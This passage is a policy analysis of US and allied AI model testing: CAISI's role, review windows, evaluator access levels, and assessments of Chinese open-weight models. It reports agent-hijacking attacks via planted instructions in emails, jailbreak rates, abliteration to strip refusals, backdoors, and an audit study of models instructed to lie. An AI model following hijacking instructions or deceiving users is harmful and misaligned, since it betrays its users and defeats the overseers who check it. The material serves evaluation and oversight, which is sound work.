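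The British institute's experience suggests roughly what evaluators could do in a window of each length. Its automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, so fourteen days would be just enough to run them, with little or no time to investigate a surprising result. Thirty days allow a second look, in which experts read transcripts and improve the prompts. An uplift study takes several weeks and would be hard to finish in a month on top of the other testing. Ninety days would leave time for one, provided the researchers had the participants and the laboratory ready.

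A longer window mainly gives testers more time for human work, since they can run hundreds of automated attempts in parallel if they have the computing power. It does not guarantee better evidence, because the developer may keep improving the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A 90-day review of an early version could produce careful findings about a model that was never going to be released. A long window works best if the developer freezes the model or the testers repeat the hardest tests at the end.

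On this evidence, 30 days is reasonable for judging whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold that the testers have already defined, but too short for deciding how dangerous the model would be in the hands of ordinary users.

### CAISI, the institute that tests

The order does not name the government's own AI testing institute. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also asked it to examine foreign AI systems and to oppose what he considered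 burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

CAISI's 2025 tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The 2026 order made the new benchmarking classified and put it under the NSA. NIST's director takes part in consultations on the review process but is not among the officials the NSA director consults before designating a model. CAISI's staff may well run some of the tests, as Semafor, a news site, expected the new process to mirror evaluations already under way. But the NSA director decides whether to designate a model.

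CAISI has had agreements with five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, provided for access to major new models before and after public release. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements. In September, CBS News (2026) reported that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review.

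Developers have given CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and CAISI says it has done more than 40 evaluations. That total is a poor measure of how thorough each evaluation was, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* praised CAISI's technical staff, who include Paul Christiano, a founding member of Britain's advisory board, but found little sign of their influence. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison is suggestive at best, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or found problems that neither the government nor the company wanted to publish.

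Funding is part of the explanation. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. According to Transformer, the British body has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. By either figure, the United States spends far less on this kind of testing than Britain does, even though it produces most of the leading models. The June order did not add funding, since it relied on existing appropriations.

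CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reported that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October Trump had directed the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

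The reporting line also changed, according to unnamed officials. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

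Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others expect CAISI to gain influence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Both could happen. Testers who brief the White House directly may be heard sooner in a 30-day review, but others will find it harder to know whether officials changed the testers' conclusions. An outside panel could reduce that risk by asking for both the testers' original technical report and the version officials approved.

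### Decisions made outside the window

The disclaimer of licensing power covers only Section 3 of the order. A later clause preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, and in June the administration used some of that authority to impose temporary export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls restricted more than foreign sales. The Congressional Research Service described the government as having required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Transformer reported that the company took it offline.

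CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier and briefed its then director, Chris Fall, on the results. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but it resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and Sacks. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

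If that account is right, the United States already had something close to preclearance in the same summer that an executive order disclaimed it. Sacks had worried that a voluntary review would turn into a licence, but in these two cases officials held up models by other means, without published criteria or a time limit. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary review would have to consider whether giving officials early access might prevent such a delay or give them a reason to impose one.

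The June cases also show a limit of technical reviews. Fast, competent testing can inform a decision only if decision-makers have agreed to wait for the results and have some idea beforehand of how they would use them. The order covers the wait for participating companies, but it doesn't address how the results would be used.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the framework's contents. The White House briefed selected companies on 4 August and has resisted requests to publish the document.

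Reporters disagree about how much the large companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. But Axios had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of the Axios story. Both reports could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text.

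In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) explained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that their main objection was that the administration had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company can plan its release around the rules, while a smaller one has to decide whether to join the process without having read about it. The White House official quoted by Axios said that the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones, which only partly answers the complaint.

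Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, filed a records request and then a lawsuit. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, but they were so heavily redacted that they showed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group's lead counsel said the group would continue the case and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

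Keeping parts of the framework secret has a reasonable justification. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the benchmark which kinds of attack the United States considers most dangerous, and perhaps which American systems it is worried about. A developer that knew the test questions could game them or try to keep a model just below the threshold. The British institute also worries about gaming. Companies may also speak more openly about an unreleased model's weaknesses if they know their answers will stay private.

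The administration's approach to secrecy fits the first of these reasons better than the second. According to tportal, the White House intended to share the designation criteria and the testing method only with developers and researchers who need them. Developers are the people who could game the test, so withholding the document from everyone else does nothing to stop them, but keeping the individual tasks secret from developers would.

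Much of the rest could be public without helping an attacker. The government could publish who may apply, how long each stage takes, what form of access it wants, who sees the results and how a company can dispute a designation, while keeping the tasks, the threshold and the findings classified. The White House has defended withholding the whole document on the weaker ground that it has no obligation to publish something merely because it is unclassified.

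Secrecy also limits how an advisory body can use the result. According to CBS News, no one is required to release test results or name the companies that took part. If a panel hears that a model is not "covered", it cannot tell whether the model did poorly, narrowly missed the threshold or was never tested. Members with security clearance could ask, but without their help the panel should not treat the lack of a designation as evidence either way.

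### The Federation's proposals and the thirty days

In October Mingyan Liu proposed two changes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Her main complaint was that the NSA director helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no technical expert outside the process can catch a mistake. She also objected that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

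To fix the first problem, the defence department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

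For the second problem, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what they do. NIST can write the criteria before a model arrives, so this would fit into a review window of any length. It might also save time, because officials would no longer have to argue from scratch about who should receive each model. A smaller company or a local utility could also use the criteria to check whether it qualified.

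Outside assessment is harder to schedule. Liu accepted that it would take extra time and resources but called this manageable, because the laboratories already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These shorten the preparations but do not make the tests run faster.

As a rough check based on the British timings, suppose the government's testers need one to two weeks for automated tests and a report, and the assessor then repeats the work at the same pace. Together they would need 14 to 28 days. The slow end would leave two days to resolve a disagreement and make a decision. If both teams also did the deeper manual testing, the slow end would exceed the 30 days.

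The proposal becomes practical if the assessor works in parallel with the government from the first day, or if it checks a sample of the government's results and repeats only the tests with results close to the threshold. The assessor could also examine the benchmark between reviews, which would use none of the 30 days. That would catch a badly designed test but not a mistake in scoring a particular model. The order also lets developers approach the government during a model's development, so an assessor could check the designation before the 30 days begin, as long as somebody repeats the most important tests on the final version.

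Two other difficulties have little to do with the thirty-day limit. Developers agree to give access to the federal government, so the confidentiality terms would also have to cover the laboratories. The laboratories would also be less independent of the NSA than of the AI companies, because the NSA belongs to the defence department, which would appoint them. An assessor that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to contradict one of its agencies. Funding from another department, or a right to report disagreements to Congress, would help.

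The administration has meanwhile moved towards outside checks that companies arrange themselves. In late September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work had stalled on a separate draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for leading developers.

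On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January 2027. These auditors could follow a model for longer than 30 days without having to delay its release. But they would work for the company they were checking, a dependence Liu wanted to avoid.

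## American tests of models already released

An AI company can keep an unreleased model from CAISI, but once it has published the weights, CAISI can test the model without the company's permission. CAISI can download the files, run them on its own servers and decide how long to take. It tested a series of Chinese models this way between September 2025 and July 2026.

The demand for such tests followed the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised Washington. Tim Fist complained to the House science committee that year that the first American reaction had relied on DeepSeek's analysis because the government had none of its own. In May the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to have its testers compare Chinese models with American ones, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute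 to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American reference models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and had built the private ones with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's online service. The results therefore cover the models but not how DeepSeek's servers handle users' data.

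The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of the 13 performance benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

The security tests produced larger differences. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. CAISI had earlier experimented with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office and a bank. In the 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The announcement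 doesn't give the underlying rates, so "12 times" could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

The testers tried to jailbreak the models by sending openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting around refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, while the American reference models answered 8%. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

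The cost comparison used a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

### From forty days to seven

DeepSeek had released V3.1 about 40 days before the report came out, and R1 more than eight months before. CAISI's later reports came faster.

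| Model | Released | Report published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

The figure for GLM-5.2 is probably too low. The report is dated 8 July but includes the stock market value of the model's developer as of 17 July, so the published version cannot have been ready before day 31.

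The seven-day report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much narrower than the others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber skills, and the testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber capability from one benchmark and warned that the margin of error was wider than for other models.

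### The GLM-5.2 report in detail

The most recent full report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI compared its capabilities mainly with those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models from the model-sharing website Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check for errors in the set-up, the testers first reproduced two of the developer's published scores. They also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, and a rushed tester who skipped this step would have recorded the shortfall as a weakness of the model. The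 testers reached the American models through cloud services, with the developers' external filters switched off so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities.

The capability tests consisted of nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. These five show the pattern:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
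| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 kept up in science and mathematics, where every model is close to the maximum score, and fell well behind in cyber and software.

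To combine such results into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

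CAISI converts a model's scores into a time lag by finding an older American model at the same level. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, but it matched Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of only four months. CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability score, which works poorly for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. A government worried about cyber-attacks should therefore use the four-month figure.

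To test for hijacking, CAISI placed the models in a simulated office and tried 31 publicly known attacks. It combined four malicious tasks with three routes of attack (email, calendar entries and documents), then used one set of examples to pick the best attack for each combination and another set to score it. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this second test covered only one malicious task and one route.

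To assess misuse, the testers wrote 30 cyber requests with an obviously malicious purpose and tried each with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack without stating any malicious purpose, so its refusals offer little protection against users who hide their intent. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. The biology test measured whether answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so it cannot show how much the model would help someone in practice.

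The report contains no cost comparison. CAISI had made one for V4 Pro in May, and the result was the reverse of the one from 2025. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so a model that fails more often would look cheaper in this comparison than in use.

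### What published weights change

Another laboratory can run the same tests on a downloaded model years later because the file stays the same, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. The laboratory needs suitable hardware and has to copy the prompts, settings and token budgets, most of which the GLM-5.2 report gives. The scores will still vary a little because models generate text partly at random.

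Such a check would already be useful. CAISI put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4%, but in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. Neither document explains the difference, which could come from random variation or a change in the set-up. Anyone with the weights and the benchmark can investigate it.

Testers with access to the weights can also remove safeguards by further tuning, or by abliteration, which edits out the parts of a model that produce refusals. Both testers and attackers can therefore make something close to a helpful-only variant without asking the developer for one. CAISI tested only unmodified models and described its misuse results as a lower bound, since they measure what prompting alone can achieve. For an open-weight model, a panel should therefore give much more weight to capability scores than to refusal rates.

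However, outsiders can repeat only half of each comparison, because they can rerun GLM-5.2 but not Mythos Preview, or GPT-5.5 with its filters off. CAISI needed the American companies' cooperation to get those results, even though the report was about a Chinese model.

A warning based on tests of published weights comes too late to prevent their release. By then people have copied the files, and the developer cannot recall them. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot had released the model but did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, four days after the assessment. But neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to wait.

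Late findings can still help governments prepare. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a success rate between about 2% and 40%. Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the network. The April test of Mythos Preview, a restricted model, therefore gave companies about three months to improve their defences before a model with planned open weights could sometimes finish the network too. On average, Kimi K3 still reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

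### Disputes over the reports

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the 2025 evaluation a political hit piece. He builds open models without refusal training, so he has a stake in the matter, but several of his complaints deserve an answer.

He objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which tend to have fewer safety layers than closed ones. CAISI did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, and the results depend heavily on whether it is the reference. In a table from CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and loses on the two cyber ones. The 2025 headline was based on a comparison of each side's best model. That is the right comparison for deciding which country leads, but a business that wants to run a model on its own computers would need the comparison with gpt-oss.

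The GLM-5.2 report has a similar problem with safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters on and the Chinese ones without added filters, reasoning that customers would receive them that way. This fairly compares how well the products are protected on delivery, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. Hartford advises developers to put a separate filter in front of any model they use.

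He also accused CAISI of conflating using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running the weights at home, which sends nothing. He was right that the evaluation offered no evidence of hidden spying code. But CAISI ran the weights on its own machines for the hijacking tests, so those results also apply to people who run the model themselves. For example, an agent on a company's own computer can still read a malicious email and send out the company's passwords.

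The political framing is hard to defend. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which benchmark scores cannot establish. Hartford also noted that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. In May 2026, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, since CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while an independent index showed a steady one. The two charts may conflict less than they seem to, because a constant lag of eight months becomes a larger gap in points if both countries speed up. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

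Hartford's complaint about secret benchmarks is the hardest to settle. CAISI keeps some tests private because a model may have trained on public ones. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, while on CAISI's suite, which included private tests, it matched GPT-5. One would expect this gap if public tests overstated the model's ability, but a badly designed private test could also produce it, and outsiders cannot tell which is the cause. CAISI replied in part that it had committed to its suite in advance and had not picked benchmarks based on the results. The Chinese models also trailed on the public cyber benchmarks, so that finding does not depend on secret questions. For PortBench, CAISI could let another government's testers inspect the tasks and rerun them.

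### The halt in publication

About a week after Trump signed the June 2026 executive order, officials including Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that testing continued internally. CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Officials have not explained the exception, but they may have been more concerned about publicity for American models. The Kimi K3 assessment, last updated on 12 August, appears to be the latest. By November, AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

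According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration on 3 August about its sudden restrictions on access to American models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported their warning that such restrictions encourage companies to switch to Chinese open-weight models. If the senators are right, American businesses are losing an official source of information about Chinese models just as they have more reason to adopt them.

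Outsiders can still download the next Chinese model and run ExploitBench on it, but they can no longer see its results on CAISI's private tests or how it compares with American models whose filters are off. They lose more with closed American models, because they cannot run the weights themselves and have to rely on the developer's system card and whatever the British institute publishes.

When CAISI doesn't publish its results, readers can't compare its conclusions with its data. In December 2025 CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. In its published table, Kimi scored 50.5 on one cyber benchmark to DeepSeek's 36.7, and the two models scored the same on the other. Readers could therefore judge for themselves whether the improvement was modest. An advisory panel that receives an unpublished CAISI finding should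 ask for the table as well as the summary.

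## How much access and time a review needs

CAISI could look inside a downloaded model for as long as it liked. Reviewers of a closed model must agree with the developer on how much time they get and what they may see, and until 2026 they had no common scale for describing those terms. A company could truthfully report "external testing" whether testers had spent a month with a helpful-only variant or three days with the ordinary product. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed a scale with three levels.

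### The three access levels

The scale rates access to the model, information about the model and time separately, then combines them.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Claimed assurance | Basic; probably finds only obvious vulnerabilities | More targeted and reliable | Probably the most accurate |
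| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 is a generous form of black-box access. Testers can use helpful-only variants and earlier checkpoints, and turn the developer's filters on and off. They can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which helps them tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it was refusing.

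At AL2, testers can train the model further on their own data, change how it selects each word, and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Log-probabilities would show the 1% directly. This works less well for long answers, because a model can phrase the same content in many ways.

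AL3 gives testers access to the model's internals. They can view and change its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and use its gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. They can also retrain the model towards a goal they choose and examine its safety filters separately.

The information covers training data, the deployment set-up, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. For the developer's tests, for example, AL1 requires only assertions about the results. OpenAI once made such an assertion to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. AL2 adds a detailed description of the methods, and AL3 adds the full reports and transcripts.

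The AL1 minimum of twenty business days, or four weeks, seems long for "basic" assurance. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 gives low assurance partly because testers lack the time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet AL2, where testers supposedly can do both, has the same minimum. Elsewhere they attribute these limitations to windows of one to three weeks. Their judgement of AL1 therefore makes most sense as a judgement about seeing only outputs, or about the short windows that developers usually give. They based the levels on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not test them, so they have not shown experimentally that four weeks of black-box testing produces weak results.

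Developers have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, a helpful-only variant is dangerous in the wrong hands, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can offer much of this access through expiring accounts on an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the company's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible because they expect it to add little security risk beyond what contracts and existing technical protections can handle. Companies have also given outsiders most of its components at one time or another. The researchers found no precedent for AL3, because no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box testing on a closed model.

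A reviewer with too little of one resource can sometimes make up for it with another. Access to log-probabilities partly compensates for a short testing window because it reduces the number of samples needed. Extra documents can also help testers understand their results sooner, but they are less useful when there is little time to read them. Some problems, however, require a particular kind of access. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with complete information about the training data.

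### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which the Commission released on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

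Under the Code, evaluation teams should have time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The Code gives "a period of at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, although Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement. The time has to suit the risk and the method, including how new the method is, so a developer could argue for less time when the tests are routine and a tester could argue for more when they are not. The American window of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 working days, so testers there would reach the Code's figure only if they could use nearly all of it.

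Under the Code, evaluation teams should have adequate access for the evaluation. Where appropriate, this includes the chain of thought, "activations, gradients, logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and the version of the model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". (Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.) Teams should also receive the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, where appropriate, and enough computing power to repeat runs.

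In Charnock and colleagues' reading, "appropriate" in these passages can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They caution that a company can follow best practice and still not comply.

It is doubtful that AL1 satisfies the Code. The Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and lists fine-tuning as one way to achieve it, which AL1 does not include. Outside evaluators work under the same appendix as the company's own team, so the elicitation standard applies to their tests too. For any risk where a determined user could retrain the model, AL2 seems the safer interpretation. A company could answer that fine-tuning is only an example, and that its own staff can do the fine-tuning while outsiders do the rest. The Code's wording permits this argument, and Charnock and colleagues accept that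 people may disagree about which level is appropriate.

The Code also lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an existing model that has already been through the process or predates the Code. A company may also do without them if it cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

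All these terms govern what a company gives its evaluators. They do not entitle a government panel to anything, but a panel can use them as a checklist when it receives an evaluator's report.

### From days towards weeks

In 2025, journalists reported that outside testers were getting only days with new models. Anthropic's system cards support these reports. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

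Testers can now at least cite a published figure when a developer offers them less. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) had compared the Code's terms with the practice of eight developers, three of them Chinese. Some testers now also receive the raw chain of thought.

Progress on time is harder to confirm. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and that many windows were much shorter. Evaluators often leave the length of the testing window out of their reports, as the British institute did for Mythos Preview. A panel that receives such a report should ask for the dates before deciding how much a clean result means.

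### Whether more data can replace access

If a developer refuses to open up its model, reviewers might compensate by running more tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) introduces a way to measure whether this works.

Suppose an auditor wants to know some property ψ of a model, such as whether a particular reply is a lie. The auditor sees only certain evidence S, and trains a small neural network h to estimate the property from it:

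ψ̂ = h(S)

The auditor's resources form a bundle r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the depth of access, from outputs alone to successive internal layers, n is the number of queries or transcripts, and p is the number of adjustable parameters in h, a proxy for computing power. For each bundle, the researchers try a range of designs and record the best score, P(r). They then connect the bundles with equal scores. If a bundle with deep access and few queries scores the same as one with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for data at that rate.

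In tests on three tasks, access mattered to very different degrees. The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, while a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between average outputs, and an auditor with black-box access already sees the outputs.

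In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made. Auditors could detect the substitutions only with access to the raw score behind the prediction, and access to the internal layers improved detection further.

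The third task is the closest to frontier models. The researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and an instruction hidden from the auditor told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The score was AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These are the averages for the four models with the largest detector:

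| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Also the internal layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Given 1,000 pairs, each with one lie and one honest reply, a detector with only the text and 100 transcripts puts about 302 pairs in the wrong order. Using 3,000 transcripts reduces this to 137, while keeping the 100 transcripts and adding log-probabilities and one internal layer reduces it to 76. On average, no amount of data in the experiment made up for the missing layer. Once the auditor had that layer, the five deeper ones added little. This is useful in a negotiation because a developer that refuses to reveal everything might agree to reveal one layer.

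How far extra transcripts could make up for lack of access to an internal layer depended on the model. For Mistral's model, 1,000 transcripts with log-probabilities scored 0.856, slightly better than the 0.849 from 100 transcripts with one internal layer. For Alibaba's Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities reached only 0.884, against 0.983 for 100 transcripts with the layer. Reviewers of a new model would not know beforehand which of the two it resembled.

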